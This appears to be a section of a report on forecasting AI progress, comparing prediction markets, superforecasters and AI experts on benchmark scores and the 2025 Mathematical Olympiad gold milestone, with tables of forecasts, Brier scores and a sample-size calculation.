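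If laboratory staff obey these rules, outsiders will get fairer prices, but the prices may not reflect a coming release until the company announces it. If some staff break them, a sudden price move shortly before a release may be the most informative thing about the market. But readers can't easily tell an insider's trade from a large bet based only on a rumour.

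## Crowds compared with AI experts and superforecasters

A market price can be a useful forecast of an AI milestone and still be less accurate than a forecast from a panel of AI researchers on the same day. Testing this requires asking both groups the same question at the same time, which nobody appears to have done systematically for a real-money market on AI capabilities. The evidence comes instead from a tournament, forecasting crowds, and one milestone for which almost everyone gave a numerical forecast.

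### What a fair comparison needs

To compare groups of forecasters fairly, they must all answer the same question, and small differences in the rules matter. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, took 69.6% as the best score by June 2023 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% with a tool that let it run code. Another replied that the rules banned calculators, but the ban appeared in a comment on one Metaculus question and may have been missing from a second. Two people with the same views about AI could have given very different forecasts if only one had seen that comment.

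The forecasters being compared must also answer on the same date and with the same information. Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50% at the end of June 2022, so a forecast from early June is hardly comparable to one from mid-July. Inside knowledge also makes forecasts hard to compare. One person who took part in two of the contests described below skipped a question because he had known GPT-4's result for months.

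The same scoring rule should apply to everyone, and it should compare groups with groups. A market price combines many people's opinions, so setting it against a single expert favours the market. Suppose each layperson's estimate has a personal error of about 10 points and a further error of 5 points that everyone shares because they have read the same articles. If the personal errors are unrelated, the typical errors are:

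- one layperson: √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 points
- the average of nine laypeople: √(10²/9 + 5²) = 6.0 points
- one expert with a personal error of 7 points and the same shared error: √(7² + 5²) = 8.6 points

The nine laypeople beat the expert although each of them knows less. Nine experts would do better still, with an error of 5.5 points. But averaging more forecasts would not remove the 5 points of error that the forecasters share.

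### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to meeting these conditions. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answer the same questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants worked through four stages, discussed their reasons, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

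On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On AI, however, the experts did better. These are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

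| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An average of 24.6% is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. If each figure is the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would vary widely but average 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, her average would be 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or lower about once in a thousand. But these four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. A single surprise could therefore explain most of both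 misses, though the superforecasters' miss is harder to excuse.

The two groups' equal accuracy overall partly reflects questions on which experts did worse. Both groups expected clean energy technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters:

| Measure for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
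| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the specialists expected faster technological progress than the generalists did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps the AI experts knew something that the superforecasters didn't, or perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject and the optimistic forecasts happened to be closer on AI. Four related outcomes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

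A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than either the experts or the superforecasters. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This is the best evidence in this report that people without forecasting skill or subject knowledge make worse forecasts, but it combines the results for all subjects, not just AI. Tournament participants also had months to discuss their answers, so some of the gap may come from effort.

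Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining several people's forecasts therefore mattered more for accuracy than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

### Trend extrapolation as a rival

Individual participants were also less accurate than two rules that require no knowledge, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

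AI benchmark scores often change quickly. The record on MATH rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. By June 2023 it was 69.6%. A forecast of no further change would have been 19 points too low, and a forecast of the same gain again would have been 24 points too high. A trend measured over several years or several benchmarks might have done better, but choosing which trend to use requires judgement.

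When a new benchmark has no trend of its own, the history of other benchmarks can help forecasters. A reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) recalled that scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on MATH rose almost exactly as much in the same time. The reader acknowledged choosing this example in hindsight, after seeing the MATH result. A fair test would also have to include benchmarks on which progress stalled.

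Forecasters may have no useful trend to extrapolate for a contest medal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, remarked that there was almost nothing to extrapolate when he forecast the Olympiad in 2022. Extrapolation is therefore a strong alternative to markets for predicting benchmark scores, but it is weak for many of the yes-or-no milestones that exchanges list.

### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023

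In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years. The forecasters submitted probability distributions rather than trading contracts, so this was a paid forecasting crowd and not a prediction market.

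| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails of the forecasts. Timing made the miss on MATH look worse, because Google released the 50.3% result on the day the question resolved, and a result released one day later would not have counted until the following year.

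Steinhardt argued that machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse. His main evidence was that in 2021 he had found the Hypermind forecast of 52% accuracy on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, even though he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had also told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. His claim is plausible, but nobody had recorded the researchers' forecasts in advance.

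Two better-documented forecasts also missed. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, another forecaster with a good record, had published a forecast under which 50.3% was even more extreme than under Hypermind's. The platform limited how wide some forecasts could be, but Lifland thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without those limits.

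In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and he and the Metaculus crowd both did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd's forecasts from the same date were similar and, in his judgement, slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, a month longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his published predictions. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote in July, although he estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. One participant in the contest suspected that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI, and thought that showing the current score beside each question might have kept uninformed people's forecasts too close to that score. Another reader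 wondered whether some forecasts dated from 2021 and had never been updated.

Steinhardt also tried to place the tournament's two groups in his ranking. They had forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024, which was still in the future, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast as a stand-in for the answer. He asked how likely Metaculus thought it was that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

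| Forecasters | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Outcomes should exceed a well-chosen 95th percentile 5% of the time. They exceeded both groups' 95th percentiles more often than that, so both groups looked too confident that progress would be limited, the superforecasters more so. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was only 55%, barely above the record that Minerva set in the summer of 2022.

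Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind. He was grading himself on two questions, and his use of Metaculus to judge the others favoured anyone who agreed with Metaculus. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's later results, which were based on real outcomes, the experts also did better than the superforecasters on the same two benchmarks.

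Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for good reasons. He correctly expected larger models to drive the gains on MMLU, but when forecasting MATH he forgot that future models would be trained on more data. A market price doesn't allow this check, because it doesn't show why anyone traded.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the best single milestone for comparing a market with experts, because all the groups made forecasts well before Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025. It also shows how hard it is to learn from one outcome.

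The earliest forecasts came from a public disagreement between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Math Olympiad (IMO) between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A reader of the post then opened a Manifold market on the question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* has two more figures, from June 2025. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) shows related forecasts from about the start of July.

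| Date | Forecaster | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Christiano | Gold by 2025 | 8% |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | Gold by 2025 | at least 16% |
| February 2022 | Manifold | Gold by 2025 | 58%, then 40% |
| By October 2022 | Tournament's experts | Gold by July 2025 | 8.6% |
| By October 2022 | Tournament's superforecasters | Gold by July 2025 | 2.3% |
| June 2025 | Manifold | Gold by the end of 2025 | 58% |
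| June 2025 | Manifold | Gold at the 2025 contest | 45% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Gold for a publicly available language model | 50% by 10 January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Gold for an open-source AI | 50% by 21 June 2026 |
| July 2025 | Manifold | Gold by the end of 2025 | 45% |

The play-money market's forecast was by far the most accurate of those made in 2022. A price of 40% has a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.84 for the tournament's experts and 0.95 for its superforecasters.

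This is much less impressive given how the price reached 40%. Soon after the market opened, a single reader bet it down from 58%, calling the trade "a steal on the merits", then complained that the money would be locked up for years unless other people came round to a much lower price. With more play money or a shorter wait, this trader would probably have pushed the price lower and made the forecast worse. The high price seems to reflect a new market with few traders and a distant payout more than superior knowledge, and it happened to point towards the right answer.

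Manifold's separate market on the 2025 contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, became less accurate as more traders joined. It stood at 77% in January 2025 with 52 traders. Later copies show it at 69% with 142 traders, 52% with 216 and 43% with 329. Its Brier score therefore worsened from 0.05 to 0.32.

The fall in price may have been a sensible response to the public evidence. One trader cited a test in which leading language models scored below 5% on the American olympiad, which helps select competitors for the international one. Others answered that a newer Google model had scored about 25%, and that systems built to write formal proofs might do better than language models. Traders could test only what companies had released, and OpenAI's gold came from an experimental model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison,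 2025) quotes the company's announcement, which says the model worked without tools or internet access in two sessions of four and a half hours.

Metaculus and Manifold had similar forecasts just before the contest. Metaculus's median date for a publicly available language model to reach the milestone was 10 January 2026, which implies a 50% chance by then, and Manifold's price was 45%. But the laboratories' models were not publicly available, so their results could settle Manifold's question without settling Metaculus's. Metaculus's forecasters gave only a 17% chance that anyone would win the main prize of the AIMO competition in 2025. That low forecast is consistent with the near-zero price of Polymarket's Olympiad contract, because winning the prize was one of the two ways the contract could settle at Yes.

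Even Manifold's two markets differed by 13 points in June. One covered only the 2025 contest and required a report within a month, while the other mentioned the end of 2025 and depended on Christiano or Yudkowsky conceding. A trader on Manifold complained about the gap and asked for clearer rules. Christiano eventually explained that he had meant an AI built before the contest. Letting an AI attempt the 2025 problems until December would have raised his forecast only from 8% to 10%.

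The result also depended on luck in the choice of problems. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five of the six, just enough for gold. Epoch AI judged those five no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than any problem AI had solved. If one more of the six had been very hard, the models would probably have missed gold and the pessimists' forecasts would have looked accurate.

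Christiano proposed that when an event happens, trust in one forecaster relative to another should change by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Yudkowsky gave the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. By the same rule, trust in the tournament's experts relative to its superforecasters should rise by a factor of 3.7. A reader objected that a factor of two was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that a much smaller change would be reasonable.

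Metaculus's forecasters also predicted too late a date for an AI to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. They expected it around November 2025, with a 25% chance by 1 March, but *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) resolved to 3 February 2025. However, the question had only 42 forecasters, and the milestone is closely related to the first.

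### Whether AI experts know better

The tournament and Steinhardt's ranking both favour AI experts over superforecasters on AI. Selection could explain part of the experts' advantage. Steinhardt suggests that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right than their colleagues, and people who expect AI to advance quickly may be more willing to enter a tournament about catastrophic risks. We therefore can't infer what the average AI researcher believes from a panel of volunteers.

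Incentives also affect how well experts forecast. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts had underestimated progress even more than forecasters had. A year later he compared formal forecasts made with a small reward for accuracy, and the experts were more accurate than the forecasters. The same researcher may forecast better when scored than in casual conversation, so reporters who collect experts' opinions by telephone may be getting careless guesses.

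Christiano's forecast shows how much a little research can change an expert's estimate. He first thought that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. That same week, with no new AI news, he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate to 8%. He later attributed his low estimate partly to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are, and partly to progress near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

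It is also unclear which kind of expert to ask. One reader of Christiano's post had won a silver medal at the Olympiad and served on the jury of a similar contest. This reader argued that gold was much more likely than Christiano had estimated, because in some years a program could score 35 of the 42 points without solving the hardest problem. In 2025 the models scored 35 by solving every problem except the hardest. Knowledge of the contest had been at least as useful as knowledge of AI. But the reader was thinking of specialised programs for geometry and equations, and general language models won the medals.

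Experts can be too optimistic as well. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 from the AI Digest survey. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast that the AI companies' combined revenue would be $17 billion, which was close to the survey's median and just over half the actual figure, so expertise made almost no difference on that question.

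The evidence supports a modest preference for AI experts over generalists in predicting benchmark scores, but only when several experts' formal forecasts are combined.

### Whether markets beat experts

Supporters of prediction markets often argue that traders should beat experts because they have money at stake and anyone who knows more can join. Asterisk reports that Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have tried internal markets with mixed success, but all the trials were small. The comparisons above don't adequately test the claim for AI either, because the 2022 tournament had no market, Hypermind's and Metaculus's forecasters did not trade, and the Olympiad is only one event.

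A proper test would record a market's price and a panel's median on the same questions at the same moments. How many questions it would need depends on how far apart the two usually are. Suppose the market gives the true probability p every time and the experts are always d away from it. The market's Brier score will then be better by d² on average. For that advantage to equal two standard errors, the number of independent questions must be

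n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

| Gap between market and experts | Questions needed when p = 40% |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,536 |
| 10 points | 384 |
| 30 points | 43 |

A few dozen questions could be enough to tell which forecasts are more accurate when the gap is about 30 points, as it was between Manifold and the tournament's experts in 2022. Gaps of five points are probably more common on contracts that settle soon, and testing them would take longer than exchanges have been listing AI contracts. The formula assumes that one side is exactly right, so a realistic test, in which both sides make mistakes, would usually need more questions.

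Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Until more forecasts resolve, it is reasonable to guess that markets beat experts on subjects with heavy trading and frequent results. For AI milestones, there is little evidence that either markets or experts are more accurate.

### Errors that nearly everyone makes

Better-informed people would have avoided the error in Hypermind's MMLU forecast. Anyone who had read about two published models could see that 72.5% was too low, and Steinhardt said so publicly at the time. In a market with enough money in it, he could have profited by correcting the price.

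The first MATH forecast was a different kind of error, because the paid forecasters, Samotsvety, Lifland and Steinhardt himself all predicted scores that were far too low. If the question had been a market, none of them would have pushed the price close to the result, and excluding uninformed traders would have changed very little. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores on questions commissioned in 2019, which suggests that the error was not limited to this contest.

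The tournament's Olympiad forecasts contain both kinds of error. Nobody knows what the true chance was in 2022, but if it was 30%, the superforecasters were 27.7 points too low and the experts 21.4. Knowledge of AI would then have removed 6.3 points of the superforecasters' error. Comparing only the two groups would have revealed that difference but not the 21.4 points of error they shared.

Forecasters can reduce a shared error once they have seen it. One tournament participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", and the next year's forecasts from Steinhardt and Metaculus were not consistently too low. But forecasters can also overcorrect. By the end of 2024, Cotra was overestimating scores on most benchmarks. A trader who had learned from 2022 to add a few points to every AI forecast would have made Cotra's forecasts worse.
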